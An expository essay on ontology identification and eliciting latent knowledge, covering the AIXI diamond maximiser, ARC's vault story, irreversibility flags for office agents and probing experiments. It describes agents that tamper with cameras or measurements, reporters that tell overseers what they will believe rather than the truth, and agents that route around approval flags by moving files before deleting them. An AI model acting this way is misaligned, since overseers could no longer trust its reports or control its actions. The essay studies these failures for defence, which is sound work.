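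To make AIXI maximise diamond, programmers would have to replace its reward with a count of the diamonds in the world. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict the data from its camera, and the programmers understand these predictions but not how each program produces them. A program might model every atom on Earth, but no general rule can extract the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program predicts the camera data by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To find "diamond" there, the programmers would have to decode the thoughts of the simulated beings.

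Programmers could instead reward the agent for pictures of diamonds, but the agent could then take control of the camera and show it pictures of diamonds. De Blanc rejected goals defined on an agent's inputs for the same reason.

A flagging criterion based on folder listings gives an office agent less incentive to cheat, because nobody rewards it for keeping the listing intact. But if asking takes time and the agent gets credit for finishing quickly, it still has a reason to prefer plans that leave the listing unchanged, whatever they do to the records.

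### AIXI-atomic: a representation fixed in advance

The programmers could instead require every hypothesis to use a format they can read. Arbital gives the example of programmers around 1900 who know about atoms but not nuclei. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated worlds made of classical atoms. Each carbon atom appears as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. To measure diamond, the agent counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. A fixed rule links simulated light falling on the camera to the data the agent receives.

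The translation map φ is then correct by construction, as long as the world consists of such atoms. It doesn't, so experiments in nuclear and quantum physics will eventually produce results that no simple world of classical atoms explains. The agent can't adopt quantum physics, because all its hypotheses describe worlds made of classical atoms. The simplest hypothesis left is that the world contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the camera.

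That hypothesis implies that the diamonds on Earth are only patterns in the computer's memory. The agent would try to increase the number of diamonds in the world outside the computer. That world doesn't exist, and Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

A more open-minded agent might consider quantum worlds too, but still find no type-6 objects in them. To see that it would behave in the same way, write the value of an action a as

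V(a) = Σ P(w) × U(w, a), summed over every possible world w,

where P is the probability of a world and U is the amount of diamond in it. AIXI-atomic sets P to zero for quantum worlds, so they add nothing to V. The open-minded agent gives them a high P but the same U whatever it does, so they add an equal amount to every action. In both cases, only the worlds made of classical atoms affect the choice.

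### A criterion that never fires

The same thing can happen to the rule about records. If the rule is written in terms of files and the company moves its records into database tables, the rule matches nothing in any plan, so F(φ(z)) = 0 for every z.

If a diamond maximiser's goal no longer referred to anything in its world model, it would probably behave strangely, and somebody might notice. The failure is harder to notice with an irreversibility criterion, because the agent keeps working as well as before but never asks the overseer, so it looks like an agent that has had no reason to ask.

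Treating "not found" as a reason to ask would make the failure obvious, because the agent would start asking about everything. But the software would then have to distinguish a plan that affects no records from a model in which it can't find records, and both give a count of zero.

An overseer can also watch the rate of requests. If an agent normally asks about five times a week, at random moments, a week without requests has a probability of e⁻⁵, or less than 1%, and is worth investigating. If the dangerous action comes up once a year, 98% of weeks have no requests even when the rule works. For rare actions, it would be better to stage a deletion in a copy of the system and check that the agent asks. Even that test could mislead if the rule still works for the old files used in the test but not for the new tables.

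### Rebinding and models with several levels

A sensible agent that learned nuclear physics would conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons and keep making diamond. Arbital calls the task of specifying this behaviour the utility rebinding problem and reports that nobody has even a candidate formula. De Blanc's search for φ does something similar, but only for small models with listed states.

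Rebinding can be necessary even without new discoveries in physics. An agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they are, and according to Arbital, this kind of change will probably come first. An overseer of office agents would face this problem whenever a supplier replaced the underlying model. The records would stay the same, but there would be no reason to expect a φ fitted to the old network's internal numbers to work on the new one.

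Real agents also can't model everything atom by atom. They need what Arbital calls a multi-level map, which represents an aeroplane as wings for aerodynamics and as atoms for chemistry. The map represents the wings as made of atoms, but the agent rarely works out the details. According to Arbital, there was no known proposal for a theory of probability for such maps. It suggests starting with two levels, perhaps with simple adding circuits as the example.

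Records can also be represented at different levels. An agent might represent the same records as "the March invoices" when it answers a customer, as rows when it edits a database, and as part of a volume when it frees up storage. A criterion tied to invoices won't catch a plan that mentions only volumes, unless something works out which invoices each volume holds. The PocketOS agent's command, for example, contained only a volume ID.

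### Asking the programmers

An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask the programmers. But Arbital argues that the agent must then find the programmers in its new model. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms and it now finds only quantum fields, it has the same problem again. Defining the programmers by a particular camera or keyboard avoids the search, but it ties the agent to that device, and the agent will treat whoever controls the device as the programmer. Arbital advises designers to record this dependency whichever option they choose.

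The regress is less serious for a flagging criterion, because an approval gate outside the agent can hold back an action until a confirmation arrives from a designated account. The agent doesn't need a concept of its overseer for this to work, although anyone who steals the account can approve any action.

Knowing when to ask is harder. AIXI-atomic would never have asked about carbon, because it had a hypothesis that fitted the evidence and a rule that returned a number, so it wasn't unsure. An agent that applies its criterion and finds no records is in the same position, so telling it to ask when in doubt wouldn't help.

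### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Sometimes the agent knows every relevant fact about a material and it is still unclear whether the material counts as diamond, as when its atoms are carbon-14. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14 by allowing any number of neutrons, but programmers in 1900 could not have written that clause because neutrons had not been discovered.

Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much we should care about it. We are used to valuing whole human minds, but minds turn out to have parts, and chimpanzees have some of them. They can plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and lack recursive language. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of mental parts is also deciding how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps without noticing, and improving the agent's knowledge of chimpanzees would not settle that question.

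The category "record" also has borderline cases. A search index built from deleted letters still contains most of their words, and an automatic draft may be the only trace of a decision. Whether wiping either one destroys a record depends on why the overseer wanted records kept.

Arbital suggests separating the technical part of the problem from the value judgment. The agent would carry over the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and ask a person about the doubtful ones. This suits a flagging criterion well, because treating a doubtful case as covered only adds a question for the reviewer. Too many questions would tire the reviewer, though, so someone still has to decide which cases count as doubtful.

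### Arbital's proposals

Arbital lists several research directions, none with results. The most basic is a "transparent prior", a restricted language for hypotheses that can still express any computable pattern but has a structure people can search. One example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables cause which others over time. In such a diagram, "the cause of this picture" has a definite meaning, which it lacks in an arbitrary program. The hope is that the model that predicts best would already have diamond as one of its categories. But the best network might simulate some other program, in which the concept of diamond would again be hard to find. Developers of today's agents have instead used networks that predict well but are hard to interpret.

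If the model is readable, programmers could search it for a category by description. For carbon, they might search for things made of three kinds of smaller parts, six of each, that bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron. They could rerun the search after every change to the model, without knowing where the category would be. This proposal looks the most useful for a flagging criterion, because programmers can count the matches. Finding none, or several, would alert the overseer to a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. "Record" would be much harder to describe than carbon, though.

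Another proposal is to show the agent labeled pictures of diamonds and have it look for their common cause, but every picture has many causes, including the camera and the person who chose it. In the records case, if an overseer labels examples by looking at folders, the cause that best explains the labels is the overseer's opinion, which leads to the human simulator. Arbital also describes a worry, which it credits to Christiano, that distant superintelligences could run so many simulations of an AI that they become the most probable cause of everything it observes.

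If these methods find several candidates, Arbital recommends that the agent ask which is right rather than pursue a weighted mixture of them. It also calls for proof that the agent has no motive to influence the answer, so that the boundary of "diamond" is fixed by past facts and the agent's future actions can't change it. Office agents need the same protection, because otherwise an agent could move invoices into a folder for temporary files and then empty the folder without asking.

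Arbital counts the goal coming detached when the agent's representation changes among the problems more likely to be averted in practice. Programmers could keep the goal attached by hand if they can read each change, or if routine changes leave some levels of the representation intact. Current agents meet these conditions only in part, since a deployed network usually stays fixed between versions but its developers can't simply read it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) also raises the possibility of an agent suddenly developing new conceptual structures that break a working translator.

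### The objection that networks learn human concepts anyway

A commenter on Arbital's page called the problem an artefact of the toy example. The commenter argued that an agent would learn the word "programmer" from experience, not from a handwritten definition in terms of atoms, and could relearn it the same way under a new physics. The commenter added that researchers who defended the problem gave a subtler justification when pressed, but that nobody seemed to have published it.

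In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) gives a reason to expect learned models to contain human concepts. A network with limited capacity needs a concept like "tree", which summarises what matters at a distance and leaves out where each cell is, while a perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest does not. Networks trained only to predict develop single neurons, or simple combinations of them, that respond to trees. Wentworth put the chance that such networks would also contain a simple representation of human values at about 70%, but the chance that this would lead to an AI with the right goals at about 10%. In this account, the hard part is pointing to the concept inside the network.

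*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (TurnTrout, 2022) applies the idea to diamonds. A network first learns about the world from a lot of general data. It is then rewarded for approaching diamonds and penalised for approaching other objects, so that it doesn't learn to seek anything shiny. Nobody has to define diamond, because the agent steers towards typical examples. The plan aims only for an agent that makes a lot of diamond, which is easier than building one that maximises it. TurnTrout leaves the ontology problem partly open. If an agent that thinks it is a robot discovers that it is running on a server farm, it is unclear what "being near diamonds" would then mean to it.

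Rules about actions may need less precision than goals. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) argues that training on human text gives models concepts such as honesty early on, but accepts that the motives built from them may still be strange. Strange motives would be disastrous in an agent that pursued a long-term goal with all its strength, because small errors in the goal would grow. An agent that only has to refuse certain actions needs to be right about enough of the cases it actually meets, much as a program can recognise cats without agreeing with people about every picture. Carlsmith concedes that an agent with long-term goals of its own might look for the nearest harmful plan that its rules don't cover.

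Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the opposite view. In 2022 he described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, gives this view a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right. He concludes that if it is, AIs could not reliably follow instructions, because the words in those instructions would have no faithful translation.

Yudkowsky's comment on that essay is more moderate. He expects an AI to have recognisable thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap with people on concepts about what one can do, and the least on concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind, such as "easy to understand". Another commenter replied that an observer could learn even those concepts as facts about the people who use them. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* similarly points out that people come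 to share each other's concept boundaries after very few examples.

If Yudkowsky's ordering is right, some parts of a flagging criterion should translate better than others. "Record" is mostly a concept about things in the world, and an agent trained on human text probably has a similar concept. "Irreversible" depends on what somebody can do, so an agent with access to hourly snapshots could correctly regard a deletion as reversible even when the overseer cannot undo it.

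## The diamond in the vault: asking the agent whether a criterion is met

An overseer could ask the agent "Is this action irreversible?" instead of searching its model for the concept of a record. A language model will always produce some answer, but getting an answer that matches the information inside the model is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

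In the story, an AI operates a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow what the machinery does. Engineers therefore train a predictor, a network that uses the footage so far to predict what the camera would show after a proposed sequence of actions. People rate some of the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest. Actions that stop a thief rate well, but so do actions that make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

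More cameras would help only until the security system found ways to fool them too. Christiano and colleagues start instead from the fact that the predictor predicts the footage correctly, which it could hardly do unless its internal computation reflected the tampering somewhere. They add a reporter, an extra output that shares this computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is in the room. Engineers train the reporter on scenes that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the building and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly about scenes that nobody can follow.

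### Two reporters with the same score

To examine how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. Real neural networks are messier, but a training method that fails in this simple case can't be relied on to work for every network that training might produce.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones, while the human simulator works only from the actions and the footage. Both get the same score on correctly labelled scenes.

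The difference is easier to pin down in symbols. Suppose that the agent and the overseer have different states but share a set of possible observations, such as videos or screens. Each of the agent's states z leads to an observation w(z), the evidence that the overseer would receive. The overseer has some prior belief about which states h are likely and about what each would look like. The direct translator applies the criterion through the translation map, F(φ(z)). The human simulator computes

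G(z) = Σ F(h) × P(h | w(z)), summed over every state h,

where P(h | w(z)) is the probability that the overseer would give to h after seeing the evidence. This is also a translation from the agent's states to the overseer's, and an easy one to find, because it goes through the one thing that the two models have in common. But it discards everything in z that doesn't affect the evidence, so any two states that look alike to the overseer get the same verdict.

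Training could well produce G before φ. People settle on a model of the world partly because it is simple and predicts well, so that model probably has a compact description, and G needs little beyond it. There is no similar reason to expect φ to be short. This comparison is rough, though, because φ and the agent's own model together come close to determining the overseer's model, so a network that learned φ might avoid much of the work of learning the overseer's model separately.

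### A backup that copies nothing

Suppose an agent that manages a company's customer database plans to delete 40,000 old records. The overseer's screen shows a green light for last night's backup. But the agent has read the backup program's settings, which still point to a folder that the company emptied months ago. From this, its world model correctly predicts that tonight's backup will finish in two seconds. If the company could not get the records back, the criterion requires the agent to ask before deleting them.

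Suppose the overseer believes that 2% of backups are unusable, and that the light turns green for every good backup and for a tenth of the bad ones. Given a green light, the probability of a bad backup is

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.002.

The human simulator therefore puts the chance of permanent loss at 0.2% and answers that the company can restore the records. The direct translator answers that the backup is empty and the deletion would be permanent.

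| Case | Light | Backup in the agent's model | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ordinary deletion | Green | Complete | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Training, failed backup | Red | Missing | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| The planned deletion | Green | Empty | Irreversible | Recoverable |

A stricter threshold would not help, because the simulator assigns 0.2% to every deletion with a green light. A threshold low enough to stop this deletion would also stop all the harmless ones.

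An agent that benefits from not having to ask the overseer will favour plans that raise no warning, so such cases can be more common than they would be by chance.

### Penalties meant to favour the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where that method would produce a bad reporter. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method, because ARC wants one that works however capable the AI becomes.

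Some methods keep the same training data and penalise features that the simulator should have. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because the simulator contains a person's whole way of reasoning about the world, while the translator needs only definitions of the concepts in the question. But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays fixed, while the translator's grows with the distance between the human model and the predictor's. That distance might grow if the predictor described the room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields. With a large enough predictor, the simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

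A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The simulator has to work everything out from the evidence, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But the penalty helps only if the training questions require hard inferences, and in the backup case the simulator only has to check a light. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than their earlier ones, and leave open whether someone could design a dataset that keeps the translator faster.

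Engineers could also penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. The simulator has to wait for the footage, which comes last, whereas the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. The counterexample is a robber who rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal. The owner will then believe the diamond is safe whatever the robber decides, so the simulator can answer before the translator. The broken backup program also settles what the overseer will believe before the agent has chosen any records to delete.

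Another proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator that compares variables 38 and 187 to find the diamond fits only one predictor, and will produce nonsense when those variables stand for something else. The simulator uses only the footage, so it works with many predictors and would be penalised. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving absurd answers if not. The check would be simple if the predictor was easy to describe, as a simulation based on a few physical laws is, however many atoms it contains. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another evasion, a scrambled simulator that would be as hard to adapt as to learn from scratch.

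The last penalty compares answers across similar situations. Suppose the backup is empty in two cases, but the light is amber in one and green in the other. The simulator's answer changes although the data is in the same state, which would look suspicious to anyone comparing the two. A bad reporter could learn to appear consistent under any check people can apply, although Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this far from watertight. Suitable pairs would also be hard to find for plans too complex for people to follow, because somebody would have to know which of the agent's states differ only in the light.

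### Better answers to train on

The other methods improve the answers. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened. If the camera has a hundred weaknesses, an observer might check three and miss the one the operator used. A reporter that imitated the observer would then get the answer wrong, while the translator would get it right. But training could find a better simulator that reasons as well as possible with human concepts and in effect checks all hundred weaknesses. It would fail only when the AI used something outside human knowledge, such as an undiscovered effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory.

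That would be a very good reporter for backups. An engineer can break a backup while its status light stays green, or try to restore one and record the result, and few ways of losing a company's files depend on unknown physics. The overseer of an office agent may therefore get most of the benefit without solving ELK. Restore tests are less useful for losses that nobody can check afterwards, such as a stranger copying a file.

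People could use AI assistants to learn more science before they label the data, so that the labels cover attacks outside current human knowledge. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and still find a counterexample, because a network that predicts may take far fewer resources to train than one that explains. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train than one that only predicts the shape. ARC wants a solution that adds little to the resources needed to build the AI, so the best human understanding available within that limit could still lag behind the predictor.

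People might instead have a computer search for the changes that would most improve their own model's predictions, and adopt those. This should close the gap in the resources needed, but the best-predicting model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict the footage very well but have no way to tell from the model whether the diamond is in the room.

The remaining problem is ontology identification, which Christiano and colleagues define more narrowly than Arbital does in its discussion of the diamond maximiser. In their definition, the AI's model has a simple probabilistic form and corresponds somehow to the human model, and the task is to find the correspondence. They compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our world. Finding ourselves in it might take years, but the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. They have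 no general account of how people would recognise the match.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of a contest for solutions, traces all of its counterexamples to a mismatch between two Bayes nets. The contest drew 197 proposals, and the center awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of the remaining ELK problem. They attributed most of the rest to networks that develop their own learning or goal-directed processes. Among the possible mismatches, they worried more about an AI whose reasoning had no parts that people would recognise as concepts than about one with a deeper model of physics.

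### Questions with clear answers

ELK counts a counterexample only if the model understands the question, knows the right answer, and still gives an answer that is clearly wrong about something concrete. Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside, which would exclude the carbon-14 diamond.

The question "Is this action irreversible?" often fails to meet this standard because it leaves open who will do the restoring, by what means and how soon. A question that specifies these details does meet it, such as "If the office manager presses the restore button on Friday, will the March report open?" A solution to ELK would therefore answer the second question reliably, but it would not guarantee a reliable answer to the first where people disagree. An overseer who writes a fixed criterion can therefore build it from questions about results. Like a penalty based on future tasks, such questions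 also cover kinds of loss that nobody thought to list. But somebody still has to decide in advance that the March report matters and that Friday is soon enough.

The agent must also have the relevant knowledge. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs of it, such as a feature of the network's computation that tracks the fact and thereby improves its predictions. The backup agent shows this sign, since tracking that the folder is empty helps it predict that the backup will take two seconds. An agent whose tasks never depend on whether backups work may have no knowledge of the subject for a reporter to translate.

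Even a perfect translation loses whatever the overseer has no concept for. If the agent's model includes bacteria and the overseer's doesn't, an infection becomes "Alice is sick". This may matter less than it seems, because events people don't understand do most of their harm through consequences they do understand. An overseer who has never heard of a particular kind of disk failure still understands that a report won't open. The danger is greater when the harm comes years later, after the last result the criterion covers.

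### Whether narrow data can be enough

A later argument is meant to show that no automatic method could safely extend human concepts from a limited set of easy cases, because the method would need information about what people value. Suppose such a method existed for the question "Can the company restore this?" It takes a predictor and some correct answers about easy cases, and produces a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never outputs "yes" when the correct answer is "no", so the flag has no false negatives. It also outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, which rules out a reporter that classifies every unfamiliar case as irreversible.

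The overseer can add the new answers to the easy set and run the method again. If each round finds a predictor with something useful in its internal computation, the process has no natural stopping point before it covers every case. Some of those cases will be so strange that people would have to decide anew what they mean by "restore". That decision depends on their values, which the original data did not include.

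A thought experiment about mirror images supports the last step. If a robot surgeon turned a dog into its exact mirror image, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A mirrored diamond would be as good as before, so geometry alone can't determine which change matters. The same issue arises with files, which may have a new creation date after being restored from a backup. The new date doesn't matter for a holiday photo, but in a patent dispute the original date may be the main reason to keep the file.

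The argument falls short of a proof. It needs perfect guarantees because errors build up. If each round has an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong answer, the chance of having none after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even if every round adds a case, the method may never cover them all. It could keep learning about backups, each one day older than the last, and never get to databases. The assumption that every round finds a useful predictor may also already contain the information whose source is supposed to be unknown.

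The main weakness of asking the agent whether a criterion is met is that success depends on which cases the overseer includes. If the overseer leaves out cases with no clear answer, as ELK does, the method can succeed on the rest without anyone deciding what people ought to mean by the criterion. No method can guarantee correct answers if those cases are included, because nothing yet makes any answer to them correct.

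The argument is right that it is difficult to recognise where the clear cases end. A reporter could try several ways of refining the overseer's concept and raise an alert if they led to different answers. For example, an owner in 1763 might keep a lump of jade in the vault, a century before anyone knew that "jade" covers two minerals. If a chemical process turned one mineral into the other, the reporter could answer that the jade was still there, but add that this answer left out a distinction the owner didn't know about.

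But some refinements would have to count for more than others. Every restored file differs from the original, at least in its position on the disk, and a reporter that treated every difference as important would raise an alert after every restoration. So the method needs some information about what people care about. For an everyday criterion it may not need much, and the overseer could supply it by listing what has to survive, such as the contents, the dates and the access rights.

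### A dictionary that makes the answers true

Another argument grants that training could produce an honest translator, a reporter with a dictionary that links words to parts of the predictor's network and that it never misreports. Training still has to select the dictionary, and the only test is whether the human answers come out true. "Recoverable" could therefore end up linked to anything that happens to be present in the right cases. Similarly, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation, but not that this interpretation is the intended one. *ELK Thought Dump*, an essay that relates the problem to philosophy, also treats semantics, the ascription of meaning, as central to the problem.

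How much this matters depends on how many candidates the dictionary allows and how many labeled cases there are. As a rough illustration, suppose a network has a million on-off features that behave like independent coin flips, and the overseer labels 30 cases at random. The expected number of single features that match every label by chance is 10⁶/2³⁰, or about 0.001. If the dictionary can also combine two features by any rule that uses both, about 4,700 of the roughly 5 × 10¹² possible combinations should match by chance. With 60 labels, that expected number falls to about 0.000004.

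More labels therefore rule out accidental matches, as long as the dictionary stays simple, but they don't rule out a feature that matches for a reason. For example, "the overseer will think the records are safe" agrees with the overseer's labels however many there are. A reporter that links "recoverable" to this feature is honest by its own dictionary and gives the same answers as a human simulator. So this argument adds little to the original problem where data is plentiful and dictionaries are simple, but it shows that a guarantee of honesty would not be enough without a guarantee that the reporter and the overseer mean the same thing by "recoverable".

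One suggested remedy is to train the reporter on the work of researchers who study the insides of networks, so that it learns to interpret the predictor rather than fit a set of answers. The researchers could start early in the predictor's training and follow each concept from when it first forms. The reporter would copy any mistakes they made, but this training would at least push it to use the network's structure. Researchers can directly test some dictionaries, which assign meanings to a network's features, by altering a feature in a trained network and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as the supposed meaning implies.

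### ARC's work in 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a different task. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls that ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda.

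*Competing with sampling* explains the Alignment Research Center's current aim, which is to learn more about a network's outputs from its internal workings than anyone could by running it on random inputs. Random tests are bad at finding rare failures. If an agent fails to flag an irreversible action in one plan out of a million, a test of 10,000 random plans has only about a 1% chance of including a miss. An estimate based on the mechanism that causes the misses would not require observing one.

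In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives his own account of ARC's plan. Researchers would record structure as training adds it to a network, use that structure to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and then train the network to lower the estimate. One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network on random inputs. Averaged over networks with random weights, it is more efficient than sampling. Real agents have highly organised weights and receive inputs from the world, and Winer reports that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure.

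The part of the plan closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an output looks good for the usual reason. For example, it might detect that a backup light is green because the program ran successfully but copied nothing. Winer writes that this work is mostly on hold and that nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture. The plan also needs a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs or states of the world. A flagging criterion with a working translation map, F(φ(z)), would be a modest example. ARC has spent very little time on this recently, and Winer considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

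Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan depends on explanations of a network's behaviour being not much harder to find than the behaviour itself, which he thinks is less likely than not. He still believes such explanations would let engineers define a training target by the cause of a pattern in the data. "Recoverable" could then refer to whatever makes a restore succeed, even when the light is green but the backup is empty. ARC hasn't developed this idea much recently because Christiano expects finding any explanations to be the harder part.

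## Probing experiments: reading knowledge from a network's activations

ARC wanted a method that would work on any network that training might produce. Other researchers tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could find a known fact in an existing network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) even when the network's output was wrong. A probe doesn't depend on what the agent says about its own plans.

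### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own row of activations, usually thousands of numbers long. Let z be the row at one layer for the last token before the agent writes its next command. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · z + b),

where w holds one weight for each number in z, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, engineers collect z for many cases whose answers they know, then adjust w and b until p is near 1 for "yes" and near 0 for "no". They usually add a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't fit accidents in the data. The network itself stays the same.

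To build a flag for irreversible actions, engineers could let an agent work in copies of a company's systems and save z before every action. After each action, they would try to restore the earlier state and label the case by whether they succeeded. In live use, software would hold back any action whose p exceeded a threshold. The probe would replace both φ and F for this one criterion. The overseer would need access to the activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet don't normally have.

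Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means the probe separates the cases almost perfectly but in the wrong order.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to follow a wrong rule when the name was Bob. In the addition set, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's questions only if its first digit was one too high.

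The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates an overseer who can check only easy cases and must rely on the probe where the model's output is wrong. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts reached 0.87, and probes trained on Bob's answers in his contexts reached 0.53, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. This share ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, excluding two sets where the gap was too small to measure reliably.

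Because Alice is always right, a probe trained on her labels could learn to track either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as possible on the type of question used for training. Choosing the layer this way requires no labels from Bob's contexts.

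They also built an anomaly detector, which learned the normal pattern of activations on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without being trained on any of Bob's examples. A detector like this could warn an overseer that an agent's answers are no longer reliably true, but it wouldn't provide the right answers.

The experiment favoured the probes in one respect. The models had learned the correct answers from the same kind of labels that the researchers used for the probes, so fine-tuning had just reinforced the concept the probes had to find.

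### Several measurements and a stolen diamond

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents cases much like the backup whose light stays green although it copies nothing. In each of its four datasets, several measurements can all indicate success when the result is bad. One dataset consists of short Python programs about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one program a robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are positive because the vault also contains a rock of the same hardness and other code has rewritten the functions that report shine and contents.

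Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where the detector isn't told which positive measurements are real. A model first learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones. The detector must then use that model to tell real successes from fake ones.

The most consistent method trained a probe on cases where the measurements disagreed. If the shine is right but the description is wrong, something like tampering has probably happened. The probe learns to distinguish such cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also detect tampering that fools every measurement. The method beat the simple baselines on three datasets, but on two of them it did much worse than a classifier trained on the true answers.

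On the fourth dataset, where the task is to judge whether a program is correct, no method improved much on the baselines. In one example of a fake success, a function meant to add two numbers doubles the first number instead, and still passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The models had difficulty predicting the test results, so their activations may have contained little for a probe to find.

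In a dataset of stories about an AI with a profit target, probes trained only on the easy, trusted cases did worse than chance. They tended to rank fake successes above real ones, so an overseer who trained a flag only on such cases could get one that tends to rank cases in the wrong order.

An overseer of backups could copy the better method by adding independent checks, such as the backup's size and how long it took. A backup that showed a green light but took only two seconds would then be a useful training case. Adding checks only helps with tampering or faults that sometimes make the checks disagree.

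### Probes trained without labels

Labels from people carry people's mistakes, so some researchers tried to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a probe whose answers obey a rule of logic. Each question appears twice, once with "yes" added and once with "no". Call the probe's outputs p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

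(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for every statement.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this rule doesn't single out knowledge. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions a fish, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms exactly zero.

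Farquhar and colleagues then showed that the problem arises in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy in identifying positive reviews fell to chance, and many had learned to detect the random word. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They caution that these probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

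For an irreversibility flag, "the user thinks this can be undone" would satisfy the rule of logic as well as "this can be undone" does. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency rules to have the same weakness, because a capable model represents many people's beliefs, and each person's beliefs can be consistent with one another.

Labels helped in these experiments, and an ordinary supervised probe worked well in all of them. In the tests with Alice and Bob, the unsupervised method recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabeled data.

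### Two labels that agree on every easy case

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates why a supervised probe can fail outside its easy cases. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could have learned either. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must sum to 1.

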